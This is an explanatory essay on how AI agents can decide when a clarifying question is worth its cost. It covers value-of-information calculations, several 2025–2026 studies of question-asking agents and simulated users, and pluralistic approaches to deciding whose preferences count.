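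Nakamura and colleagues also found that the instructions had caused much of the disagreement on one of the 14 tasks. They rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and then everybody coded the texts again. Chance-corrected agreement among the human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models came close to the same level.

An agent could try something similar before it interrupts anyone. It could add a likely detail to the request, such as "the client must not see our old prices", and predict again how people would vote on deleting the drafts. If the predicted disagreement disappears, the agent should ask about that detail. If the agent still predicts disagreement about the file names however much detail it adds, the cause is probably taste, and two sample listings would help the user more than a question about the facts. Nakamura and colleagues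 studied the coding of political texts, so somebody would first have to test whether the method works for the choices agents make.

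## Working out whether a question is worth its cost

A prediction of disagreement doesn't measure how much a wrong guess would harm the user. An agent should ask only if the value of information, the average gain from having the answer before acting, is greater than the cost of asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which studies when agents should ask during long tasks, traces this idea to papers by D. V. Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966.

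### The rule for two actions

Suppose an agent can do A or B, and the probability that its user wants B is $p$. Doing A when the user wanted B costs the user $\ell_A$, doing B when the user wanted A costs $\ell_B$, and the right choice costs nothing. The expected loss is then $p\,\ell_A$ for A and $(1-p)\,\ell_B$ for B. Without asking, the agent does best to take the action with the smaller expected loss. If it knew the answer, it would always choose correctly and lose nothing. The value of the answer is therefore the whole expected loss of the best immediate action:

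$$\text{VoI} = \min\{\,p\,\ell_A,\; (1-p)\,\ell_B\,\}$$

If a question costs $c$, the agent should ask when VoI is greater than $c$, which happens when

$$\frac{c}{\ell_A} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{\ell_B}$$

With more than two actions, the agent still finds the action with the smallest expected loss and asks only if that loss exceeds $c$.

An answer's value, before subtracting the cost of asking, can't be negative, because the agent could ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. The value is zero if every possible answer would lead to the same action. For example, if company policy requires file names to start with the date, asking which order the user likes best is a waste of time. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that an answer can also matter by changing what the agent is authorized to do.

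### The folder in minutes of the user's time

To apply the rule to the shared folder, we can measure every loss in minutes of the user's time. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a question takes 2 minutes, including the time the user needs to get back to other work.

For the file names, 60% of people want the date first and 40% want the topic first, and a wrong choice wastes 3 minutes. Putting the date first has an expected loss of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 minutes. This is less than the 2 minutes lost to a question, so the agent renames the files without asking.

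Most people (95%) want the drafts deleted, and 5% would object. Rewriting a deleted draft that somebody needed takes 120 minutes, and the clutter from keeping unwanted drafts wastes 5 minutes. Deleting therefore loses an average of 0.05 × 120 = 6 minutes, and keeping loses an average of 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 minutes. Keeping the drafts is the agent's best choice without asking, but that loss is large enough that it should ask.

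Now suppose the agent can also archive the drafts, which takes 1 minute of the user's time whether or not they wanted the drafts. Archiving is now the best immediate action, and because it loses only 1 minute, the agent should do it without asking.

| Decision | Expected loss of acting now | Value of the answer | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| File names | Date first 1.2, topic first 1.8 | 1.2 | Put the date first |
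| Drafts, no archive | Delete 6, keep 4.75 | 4.75 | Ask |
| Drafts, with an archive | Delete 6, keep 4.75, archive 1 | 1 | Archive |

An even split is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for asking. If people split 50/50 on file names, the answer would be worth only 1.5 minutes, which is too little to justify asking. But the agent should ask about the drafts even when only 5% of people would object. Without an archive, the answer is worth most (4.8 minutes) when 4% would object, and only 2.5 minutes when half would.

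This makes predictions of disagreement harder to use, because the agent needs to know the size of a small minority. If 1% of people would object, deleting has an expected loss of 1.2 minutes and the agent should delete without asking, but if 5% would object, it should ask. Four annotators picked at random would include nobody from a 5% minority 81% of the time, so datasets with a few labels per item can't separate these cases.

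### When the user's answer may be wrong

The rule so far assumes that the user answers truthfully and knows the answer. But the user may misread the question, or agree to delete a draft without knowing that a colleague still needs it. Suppose that each answer is wrong with probability $e$, whatever the user really wants. An agent that follows the answer still loses something on average, and the value of asking falls to

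$$\min\{\,p\,\ell_A,\; (1-p)\,\ell_B\,\} - e\,\big[\,p\,\ell_A + (1-p)\,\ell_B\,\big]$$

or to zero if this is negative, since the agent can then ignore the answer. For the drafts without an archive, the value is $4.75 - 10.75e$. If one answer in ten is wrong, asking is worth 3.7 minutes and the agent should still ask. If more than about one in four is wrong, asking is worth less than the 2 minutes it costs, and the agent should just keep the drafts.

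A user can also reply "whatever you think", which takes the same 2 minutes but gives the agent no information. If one user in five replies like this and the others answer correctly, the question is worth 80% of 4.75 minutes, or 3.8 minutes.

### Confidence thresholds and information gain

A simpler method is to ask whenever the agent's confidence is below a fixed threshold, such as 80%. In the folder example, this gets both choices wrong. The agent is only 60% confident about the names, so it asks a question that isn't worth 2 minutes. It is 95% confident that the user wants the drafts deleted, so it deletes them without asking.

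A confidence threshold for asking works only if it changes with the stakes. If asking has a loss of $c$ and either mistake has a loss of $\ell$, the agent should ask when its confidence is below $1 - c/\ell$. This is Chow's rejection rule with $c/\ell$ as the penalty for rejecting. For a question that takes 2 minutes, the threshold is 98% when a mistake wastes 120 minutes and 33% when it wastes 3. With two options, the agent's confidence in the likelier one is always at least 50%, so it never asks in the second case.

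An agent can also choose questions by information gain, which is how much it expects the answer to reduce the entropy of its beliefs. A truthful answer about the names removes 0.97 bits of uncertainty, and one about the drafts removes 0.29 bits. By this measure the question about names is more than three times as useful, although its answer is worth only a quarter as much to the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is the value of information in the special case where questions are free and the only reward is for being certain.

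### Estimating the value with a language model

Real requests don't come with a list of probabilities and losses. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had a language model estimate the probabilities, while the researchers set the rewards and the cost of a question. Their method works as follows:

1. The model assigns a probability $b(\theta)$ to each thing $\theta$ that the user might want.
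2. The program works out the expected utility of the best immediate action, $V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta, a)$, where $U(\theta, a)$ is how good action $a$ is for a user who wants $\theta$.
3. The model proposes a few questions with a short list of possible answers, such as yes and no.
4. For each question, the model predicts how a user who wanted each $\theta$ would answer. This gives the probability $p(y)$ of each answer $y$.
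5. The model estimates its probabilities again as if it had received each answer, which gives $b_y$.
6. The program calculates the net value of each question, $\sum_y p(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b) - c$.
7. If the best question has a positive net value, the agent asks it, updates its probabilities with the real answer and starts again. Otherwise, or when it reaches a limit on questions, it acts.

They tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks:

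- Animals: guess which of 100 animals the other player has in mind, for a reward of 1.
- Diagnosis: identify which of 15 conditions a patient has, for a reward of 10.
- Flights: predict which of three flights a user prefers, after seeing five of the user's earlier choices.
- Shopping: buy a product on a test website from a request that leaves out details such as size or colour.

Dong and colleagues compared their method with agents that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, asked when they judged it necessary, or asked until their stated confidence reached a threshold. They tried several settings for the fixed number and the threshold and used the best of them in the comparison. They report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

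In one game, where each question cost 0.05, the agent that used a 90% confidence threshold needed 17 questions to identify an alpaca. The value-of-information agent stopped after 8, at 55% confidence, and also guessed correctly. In a diagnosis game, the threshold agent stopped after 9 questions, at 90% confidence, and was wrong. The value-of-information agent calculated that another question was still worth 0.7, continued to 13 questions and got the diagnosis right.

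Dong and colleagues also varied the cost of a question for Gemini on the combined animal and diagnosis games:

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never ask) |

The value-of-information method is most useful when questions have a moderate cost. At the highest cost, it did worse than never asking. An agent with correct estimates of a question's value would ask only when it expected to gain, so the agent's estimates must have been too high. This is perhaps because it picks the question with the highest estimate, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. The model's probabilities were also less reliable for diagnoses than for animals. When questions were nearly free, GPT-4.1 scored 14.40 on the combined games by always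 using its full allowance of questions and 14.14 with the method.

### Letting the user correct the agent afterwards

Dong and colleagues assume that the interaction ends when the agent acts. In practice a user can often say "no, sort them by topic", and this correction gives the agent the same information as an answer would have. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include corrections in a method they call REVOIR, short for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning. It compares two values:

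$$V_{\text{act}}(b) = R(b) + \mathbb{E}\big[R(b') - C_{\text{correction}}\big]$$

$$V_{\text{ask}}(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{act}}(b'')\big] - C_{\text{question}} - C_{\text{answer}}$$

Here $R(b)$ is the expected reward of acting on the agent's current beliefs $b$. The agent's beliefs would be $b'$ after a correction and $b''$ after an answer. If the user accepts the first attempt, the correction term is zero. The agent asks only if $V_{\text{ask}}$ is larger.

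In the question-answering tests, a language model writes five guesses at what the user meant and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then proposes five questions. For each question, it simulates the user's answer under every guess, drafts the response it would then give, and scores that response. Messages are penalized only when they exceed a word limit set by the user, and the penalty grows with the excess.

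The first test of REVOIR used ambiguous questions such as "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which could refer to the 1947 film or a remake. A simulated user knew the intended meaning. In the setting where the agent's first answer ended the conversation, a small Llama model scored 0.49 out of 1 without asking anything and 0.62 when it had access to the correct answer. REVOIR reached 0.55 with an average of 5.6 questions. A version that maximised information gain asked up to 9 questions and stayed below 0.54, because it kept asking about things that didn't affect the answer.

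When the user could correct the agent, REVOIR asked less. With the highest word limits, its questions per conversation fell from 5.6 to 2.6, the user made 1.3 corrections, and its answers were slightly better. With the lowest limits, its questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0, but the user made 1.2 corrections, so total interruptions rose a little. By contrast, an agent that asked until its uncertainty was low asked more questions when the user could correct it, rising from 3.9 to 9.9.

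The second test was a simulated kitchen, where the agent had to cook while respecting preferences that the user hadn't mentioned, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had example users to learn from. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested whether models would work this out themselves given longer to reason. They ran GPT-5.4-mini on the ambiguous questions at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. The researchers think the model used the extra reasoning to write a better answer to its first interpretation rather than to consider whether that interpretation was right. They saw similar trends in other small models.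 An agent that reasons well may therefore not ask sensibly, although the study didn't include the largest models.

In the folder example, the agent can rely on the user to correct the file names later, since a user who dislikes them will notice and can say so. It can rely on corrections for the drafts only if the user notices in time. Suppose the agent puts the drafts in a recycle bin that empties after a month, and restoring them takes 10 minutes. If everyone who objects notices within the month, deleting has an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 minutes, and the agent needn't ask. If half of them notice too late and lose 120 minutes each, the expected loss is 3.25 minutes, and the agent should ask. Asking becomes the better choice when about 27% of those who object would notice too late.

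### Missing details in a tool call

Agents usually act by calling tools, which are functions with named settings. A tool for booking a meeting might need a date, a time and a room. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAGE-Agent, which uses these settings to calculate how much a question is worth. If a setting has a known value, its certainty is 1. If the user left it open and there are $n$ possible values, its certainty is $1/n$. The certainty of the whole call is the product of the certainties of its settings.

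Suppose a clean-up tool can sort files by date, topic or author, and can either move drafts to the recycle bin or delete them permanently. With six possible calls, the agent has a 1/6 chance of picking the right one. Asking about the sort order leaves two possible calls and raises the chance to 1/2, a gain of 1/3. Asking about the type of deletion leaves three and raises the chance to 1/3, a gain of only 1/6, so SAGE-Agent would ask about the sort order first.

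The agent should ask about permanent deletion before sort order, because a wrong deletion can do far more harm. The method scores a call only by whether it matches what the user wanted, so every mistake counts the same. To follow the value-of-information rule, it would need a separate loss for getting each setting wrong.

SAGE-Agent also subtracts a penalty for asking about the same setting again, and stops when the best question would gain less than a tenth of its current certainty. Suri and colleagues tested it on 716 simulated requests involving documents, vehicles, shares, travel and files. On ambiguous requests with GPT-4o, it asked 1.39 questions per task and got 60% of tool calls exactly right. The best alternative asked 2.56 and got 56% right. On requests that already contained every detail, SAGE-Agent still asked 1.08 questions per task, when the right number was close to zero. This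 may be partly because the penalty doesn't apply to the first question about each setting.

### How people make the same decision

People seem to weigh uncertainty against cost in a similar way. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, asked 125 people to imagine situations such as working in a bar when a customer asks, "What drinks do you have?" They could list everything, list only the soft drinks or only the cocktails, or ask what the customer wanted. The researchers varied the number of drinks (four or eight) and whether the customer's preference was obvious or equally likely to be either type.

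With eight drinks, people asked more often when they were unsure what the customer wanted. With four, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, and people who were unsure tended to list all the drinks. Listing four drinks, like archiving the drafts, takes little effort and works whatever the other person wants.

The researchers explained this with expected regret, the expected loss of the best immediate action. They gave an ideal answer a value of 1 and estimated the other values from people's choices. On these values, the expected regret for the long list is 0.32 when the preference is a toss-up and 0.17 when it is fairly clear. For the short list it is 0.11 in both cases, because listing everything is the best immediate action either way. A model with both uncertainty and cost fitted people's choices better than versions without one or the other.

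A second experiment used instructions instead of questions. In it, 120 people read scenarios in which, for example, a friend says, "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. They rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to open a cabinet and how likely they were to ask which one. Ratings for asking were about 20 points higher when there was more than one option, but were the same for two options as for three. Ratings for acting fell as the number of options grew.

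The researchers also compared minor mistakes, like opening the wrong cabinet, with serious ones, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Higher stakes raised the ratings for asking by only about 4 points. Calculating the value of information would produce a much larger difference, unless people already thought asking was worthwhile when the stakes were low. That is plausible, since asking a friend in the same room takes almost no effort. The experiments didn't vary how much trouble it was to ask, so they can't show whether people would ask less if their friend was busy.

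### A question doesn't have a fixed price

In the examples so far, every question has the same cost. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a person who supervises several agents at once and can answer only one question at a time. Each question has separate costs for the notification, the answer and each period that the task waits. The agent can also search existing records for the answer, both before and after it asks.

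Suppose the agent has asked and has nothing else to do. It should search again while the person is busy if

$$q\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > s$$

where $q$ is the chance that the next search succeeds, $s$ is its cost, $\eta$ is the cost of the person's answer, $w$ is the cost of waiting for one period, and $a$ is the chance that the person is free in any period. A successful search saves the answer and an average wait of $1/a$ periods. In one of their examples, the first search has a 30% chance of success and the chance falls after each failure, so the agent should give up after five failed searches. When it should ask depends on the cost of a notification. It should ask immediately if a notification costs 1.5 times as much as an answer, but search three times first if it costs 8 times as much.

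An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because it can work while it waits. In the folder example, the agent should send the question about the drafts first, then rename files until the user replies. Asking after renaming the files would still interrupt the user and could delay the task.

Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what other agents need from the same person. Wang and colleagues give an example with one urgent task whose answer is probably in the records and a less urgent one whose answer probably isn't. With only these two tasks, the person should answer the urgent question first. But if a third agent has a question that only the person can answer, the person should start with the less urgent of the first two, because the agent with the urgent task will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for the third. In simulations of 864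 sets of three or four tasks, a policy based on estimates of how much each pair of tasks delayed each other had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three common rules for when to ask. The model assumes that every answer is correct and that the agents know how likely each search is to succeed.

### Simulated users

Most of these tests use a language model in place of the user. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, compared such simulated users with people. An agent had to make a plan, such as routes for two vehicles collecting passengers from home, and an operator knew facts missing from the records, such as when one vehicle had to be back. Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from a simulated operator with ordinary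 instructions.

This matters most for agents that act first and rely on corrections, because they learn much less from "that's wrong" than from "vehicle 1 has to be back by ten". Corrections still helped with human operators, where 33% of first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 8% of final plans after up to two revisions. But an agent that expects every correction to contain the missing fact will overestimate the value of acting first.

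To check their simulated user, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked human annotators whether the final answer in each of 89 conversations would have satisfied the person asking. The annotators agreed with the simulated user on 72, but they would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. Real users may therefore correct an agent less often than the simulation suggests. The researchers also had the simulated user give a useless reply, such as "I don't remember exactly", to one question in five. REVOIR still gave the best answers when the first answer ended the conversation, even though it didn't account for such replies.

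### Invented utilities

The method also depends on numbers that someone must choose. Dong and colleagues valued a correct diagnosis ten times as highly as a correctly identified animal. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that different kinds of loss have no obvious common unit. An answer that is too long wastes time, but breaking down the wrong door may be irreversible. The folder example has the same problem, since a colleague who loses a record of what the client was promised may lose more than time.

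Rough numbers are sometimes enough. If 5% of people would object to losing the drafts and there is no archive, the agent should ask whenever losing a draft would waste more than 40 minutes of someone's time. The decision is the same for 60 minutes as for 240, so the agent needs a better estimate only when the loss might be close to 40.

Tang and colleagues avoided inventing values by choosing problems that a program can solve exactly. For each missing fact, the program calculates how much worse a plan might have to be if the agent doesn't know whether the fact is true. It uses the worst case rather than the average, so it doesn't need probabilities. In a task about blending sweets, the records contain the wrong prices for two ingredients. Correcting the price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but doesn't change the best recipe, so knowing it is worth nothing. The price of maltose is worth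 asking about because correcting it changes the recipe.

They paired many of the useful facts with facts that sounded just as important but wouldn't change the plan, and tested whether models asked about the right ones. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the useful facts and 32% to 41% of the useless ones. The strongest, GPT-6.1 Sol, produced an impossible first plan in 58% of the 43 tasks, though it planned almost perfectly when given all the facts. On most of the larger tasks, it asked roughly 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the useful facts. The models had no procedure for calculating a question's value, and they seem to have judged it poorly on their own.

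### Looking only one question ahead

Dong et al. and Nguyen-Hien et al. both calculate the value of a single question by assuming that the agent will act straight after the answer. This gives the wrong value when facts are useful only in combination. In one of the vehicle tasks, no passenger may ride for longer than 25 minutes. Learning this limit is worth nothing to an agent that knows only the records, because its best plan already meets the limit. Once the agent knows the other missing facts, its best plan would break the limit, so learning it is worth 0.141 on a scale where an impossible plan loses 1. By contrast, learning when one vehicle must return is worth 0.353 alone and 0.007 once the agent knows everything else.

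An agent that looks one question ahead would sensibly ask about the return time first. But if every remaining question is worthless by itself, it will stop asking even when two answers together would change the plan. It could also calculate the value of pairs of questions. This would take several times as much computing, because five candidate questions make ten pairs, and each pair of yes-or-no questions has four possible combinations of answers to simulate. The extra computing may be worth doing to avoid a mistake when an action is irreversible, such as deleting the drafts.

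## Whose preference should decide

The value of a question, as calculated so far, is an average over everyone who might have given the instruction. A small group barely affects that average, so an agent that maximises it can serve that group badly every time. The average is also taken over the wrong people when the outcome affects others besides the user.

### A user who differs from the majority

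Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, modelled an agent that has to infer many preferences from a few answers. In the shared folder, these might be $n$ yes-or-no details, such as whether the date comes first, whether drafts get their own subfolder and whether to abbreviate client names. The model has four parts:

1. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes. Members of one group start with "yes" to every detail, and members of the other start with "no".
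2. Each user then departs from the group's taste on each detail with probability $p$, which is the noise.
3. The agent knows the size of the groups and the value of $p$, but not which group the user is in. It asks about $k$ details and guesses the rest.
4. The user's utility is $U = n - k - B$, where $B$ is the number of wrong guesses. A question therefore costs as much as a wrong guess.

With ten details, two equal groups and $p = 0.1$, an agent that asks nothing gets half of its guesses wrong, for an expected utility of 5. If it asks one question, the answer identifies the user's group with 90% probability. Each of its nine remaining guesses is then wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the expected utility rises to 10 − 1 − 9 × 0.18 = 7.38. A second question would lower it to 6.56.

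With $p = 0.4$, asking the same question lowers expected utility from 5 to 4.68, because the chance of a wrong guess falls only from 0.5 to 0.48. One answer is weak evidence of the user's group, which is itself weak evidence of the user's other tastes. In this example, a question is worth asking only if $p$ is below one third.

Now suppose that 90% of users are in one group and 10% in the other, with $p$ again at 0.1. The agent does best on average by asking nothing and guessing what the majority would want:

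| Policy | Majority user | Minority user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing, guess the majority's taste | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Ask one question and follow the answer | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |

A user who gives an answer typical of the minority is equally likely to belong to either group, because a majority user with one unusual taste (0.9 × 0.1) is as likely as a typical minority user (0.1 × 0.9). The agent can follow such an answer without lowering the average any further, and both groups then get the same result. Each minority user gains 6.4 points and each majority user loses 1.6, but there are nine times as many majority users. Asking is therefore the better policy only if a point for a minority user counts at least about 2.3 times as much as a point for a majority user.

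Whether asking helps also depends on the number of details, $n$. With a 90/10 division and no noise, one question reveals the group and everybody gets $n - 1$, whereas guessing gives an average of $0.9n$. Asking therefore raises the average when there are more than ten details or, more generally, when $mn$ is greater than 1, where $m$ is the minority's share. With noise and the same division, Park and colleagues found that asking never raised the average for three or six details, but sometimes did for thirty. An agent that can ask only one question should therefore ask about a preference that predicts many others.

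### Giving more weight to the worst-off

A developer who cares most about users with bad results can replace average utility with

$$W = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[U^{\,1-\gamma}\big]$$

Here $\gamma$ measures aversion to inequality. When $\gamma$ is zero, $W$ is the ordinary average. When $\gamma$ is 2, raising one user's result from 1 to 2 counts 36 times as much as raising another's from 8 to 9. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, only the worst results matter. The formula uses each person's result rather than a group average, so it also protects a user in the majority group who has unusual tastes.

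As $\gamma$ increases, the best number of questions rises and then falls. With 25 details, equal groups and $p = 0.1$, it is 4 at $\gamma = 2$, 6 at $\gamma = 5$ and 2 at $\gamma = 10$, and it eventually reaches zero. It rises at first because extra answers make the agent less likely to put a user in the wrong group and get most of the details wrong.

It falls because asking questions can reduce a user's utility to zero. With ten details, a user who answers ten questions gets a perfect folder but a utility of zero, the same as after ten wrong guesses. At very high $\gamma$, the agent minimises the chance of a zero. If it asks nothing and chooses half the details to suit each group, a user gets zero only if they disagree with all ten choices, which happens about 6 times in a million when the groups are equal and $p = 0.1$. After one question, nine wrong guesses are enough to give a user zero,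 and the chance doubles to about 12 in a million.

The fall to zero questions therefore depends on the penalty for each question. Park and colleagues also tested a smaller penalty, 0.3 of that for a wrong guess, using rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people. They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked, and used a decision tree to pick the most informative questions. Asking fewer than three questions did not improve average utility, and asking four was best. At $\gamma = 5$ the best number was nine, and at $\gamma = 10$ it was all ten. A user who answers ten questions at this smaller penalty still has a utility of 7, so there is no longer a reason to stop asking.

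The sushi data support the claim that the right number of questions depends on how much weight unusual users get. They don't show that anyone would tolerate ten questions about sushi, because the researchers replayed old rankings rather than questioning people live. The model also assumes that each question burdens every user equally. Answering may take much more effort for someone who works in a second language, and if such people are mostly in the minority, extra questions help them less than the model predicts.

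Majority defaults also make everyone's results alike. In the example with 25 details, the variety of the agent's outputs, measured as entropy, was 1.23 with four questions, 2.42 with six and 1.50 with two. More concern for the worst-off increased variety only as long as it led the agent to ask more questions.

### When memory can replace a question

An agent can ask fewer questions if it remembers the answers. Park and colleagues leave memory to future work, but their model can be used to estimate its benefit. Suppose that users return with new tasks, each with ten new details, and never change groups. In the 90/10 example, one remembered answer gives both groups an expected utility of 8.2 on each later task without further questions. Always guessing the majority's taste gives the same average but leaves the minority with 1. Three remembered answers raise both groups to about 8.8, close to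 the 9 they would get if the agent knew each user's group for certain.

In October 2026, OpenAI added a subsection called "consider context carefully" to its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The subsection explains how a model should use memories and earlier conversations to understand what a person wants (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

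An agent can rely on a user's earlier choice instead of asking again if the expected harm from acting wrongly is then less than the burden of asking. With the earlier figures for the drafts, the agent could delete them without asking only if the chance of an objection was below about 1.7%. Suppose 5% of all users would object, but only 1% of those who have chosen deletion before. A record of that choice would then be enough. But if the earlier folder was private and this one is shared, the 1% may not apply, and the agent should ask again.

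A preference the user has stated, such as "always put the date first", is also stronger evidence than one the agent has inferred. Even the best profiles that Pitis and colleagues inferred from earlier choices were wrong 24% of the time. For file names, that error rate wastes an average of only 0.7 minutes, so the agent needn't ask, but it would be far too high for the drafts.

Stored preferences can expose things that a user would rather keep private. Tastes may be tied to income, race or gender. Park and colleagues have their agent ask about single details partly because users may not want to reveal which group they belong to. A travel agent that stores "prefers buses to taxis" can plan the next trip without recording a guess about the user's income.

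### What the user's answer leaves unsettled

An agent can learn what its user wants by asking or from its memories. The user's preference is enough to decide what to do when the consequences fall on the user, but not when they fall on other people.

Suppose that deleting the drafts that belong to a colleague has the same expected loss as before, 6 minutes, but of the colleague's time. If the user knows nothing about the colleague's work, the expected loss is still 6 minutes after the user answers "delete them", so even a sincere answer has no value for this part of the decision. Asking the colleague could remove the loss, and would also give the colleague a chance to refuse.

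Disagreements about moral and political values often concern decisions that must be the same for everyone. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) used a questionnaire to learn how people would prioritise COVID-19 patients. Of the 193 participants, 128 had preferences that no other participant shared. An agent that learned every participant's preferences would know exactly how they disagreed, but a hospital would still need one policy for all its patients.

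Suppose the chair of a residents' association asks an agent to write to the council about a proposed homeless shelter. If the letter is personal, the agent can ask whether the chair is for or against the shelter before writing. If the letter will go out in the association's name, the agent can't infer the members' views from the chair's answer or treat it as their agreement. The people who would sleep in the shelter also have a stake, though they may have no vote in the association.

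The four main positions are that the agent should follow the user within limits, present the main views, represent the population, or refer the matter to someone with authority. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) precisely defines three kinds of pluralism that correspond to the first three positions. The paper is mainly about chatbots, so some of its ideas work less well for agents that have to act.

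### Following the user within limits

A model has steerable pluralism if it can adopt a perspective that someone specifies, such as a value or a school of thought, and respond consistently with it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalization to one user's values as a case of this, and *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes the idea as user sovereignty.

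The argument for following the user's preference is that the agent would otherwise often follow the developer's. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that many language models lean towards the views of people who are male, White, American, liberal and wealthy. A model that can't depart from those views is of little use to people who don't share them. On this view, the agent should write the chair's personal letter for whichever side the chair supports.

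Somebody still has to decide which perspectives are permitted, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that any such list will be partly arbitrary. They also warn that broad labels lead to stereotyping. If the agent knows only that the chair is a conservative, it may write the letter it expects from a conservative and miss that the chair volunteers at a shelter. Asking the chair about their own reasons would avoid this mistake.

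For agents, the most important limit on following the user's preference is that it becomes much harder to defend when the user's choice binds people who disagree, as it would if the chair committed the association's money to a campaign. Following the user is easy to defend for personal matters such as a letter, a diet or a filing system.

### Presenting the main views

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues first separate correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree. The window for a question $x$ is then

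$$W(x) = \{\,y : y \text{ is a reasonable answer to } x\,\}$$

and the model should give every answer in it. To find the window, a developer could survey people, group similar answers together and drop those with too little support.

If the chair wants a briefing to understand the dispute before taking a side, the agent can set out the main arguments for and against the shelter. It should look up the number of beds, since that is a matter of fact. Sorensen and colleagues warn of false balance, where a fringe opinion appears beside a widely held one as if the two were equal. They suggest stating how much support each view has, but add that language models of the time were poor at this.

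Newer methods produce such answers with less computation. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a base model with several models trained on particular communities and used another model to summarise their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several perspectives by itself. The developer still has to judge which perspectives are reasonable.

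An agent often has to do more than present views, because it must either send the letter or not. Presenting the views helps when the person reading them has the right to choose. Sending the chair a list of options, however well designed, doesn't consult the members.

### Representing the population

A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as members of a chosen population would. If 60% of residents support the shelter, the model supports it in 60% of its answers. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this mainly for simulating people, for example to test a survey before sending it out, and say it's unsuitable where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

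An agent should not choose at random in proportion to how many users prefer each option. Suppose that 60% of users want the date first in file names. An agent that always puts the date first is right for 60% of them. An agent that chooses at random in the same proportions is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Park and colleagues proved more generally that, in their model, choosing at random never beats the best fixed choice, however much weight the worst-off get. An agent can use the distribution of preferences to predict disagreement, but it needs another rule to decide what to do about it.

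An agent also can't treat a chatbot's own answers as a sample of the public. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers with human survey answers before and after the training that makes the models helpful assistants. They measured the distance between the two distributions of answers, with zero meaning a match. For American respondents, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma, and nearly all their other comparisons moved in the same direction. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the sizes of the gaps may have changed. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes a partial counterargument that longer conversational answers usually include a few different views, so a model that gives everyone the same answer may still present more than one side.

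Another way to represent a population is to average its preferences, but this can leave a minority with less than its share, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) models a majority and a minority that give different weights to the features of an outcome, such as who is at risk in an unavoidable car accident. Suppose the minority is 30% of the population and a designer averages the two lists of weights in proportion to group size. If the lists are at right angles, so that one doesn't help to predict the other, the minority gets its way in about 26% of the cases where the groups disagree. If the lists point in nearly opposite directions, at 150 degrees, it gets its way in about 13% of those cases.

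*Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) asked people which measures of a job-matching system's quality mattered to them. The 89% of respondents in the two largest clusters cared only about how well the system performed, while those in three small clusters were generally concerned with its fairness. Averaging these answers would give fairness very little weight, even though unfair matching does the most harm to small groups.

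### Choosing the jury openly

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, accept that no single decision will satisfy everyone and have the designer state whose views count. They built a system for judging whether online comments are toxic, which works like this:

1. It learns from a dataset that records who gave each label, so that it can predict how each individual labeler would rate a new comment.
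2. The designer fills twelve seats by characteristics such as gender, race and political affiliation.
3. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description and predicts every juror's rating.
4. It averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages as the verdict.

The system also shows how each juror would have voted and can find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. It models individuals, so a designer can see how much people within a group disagree.

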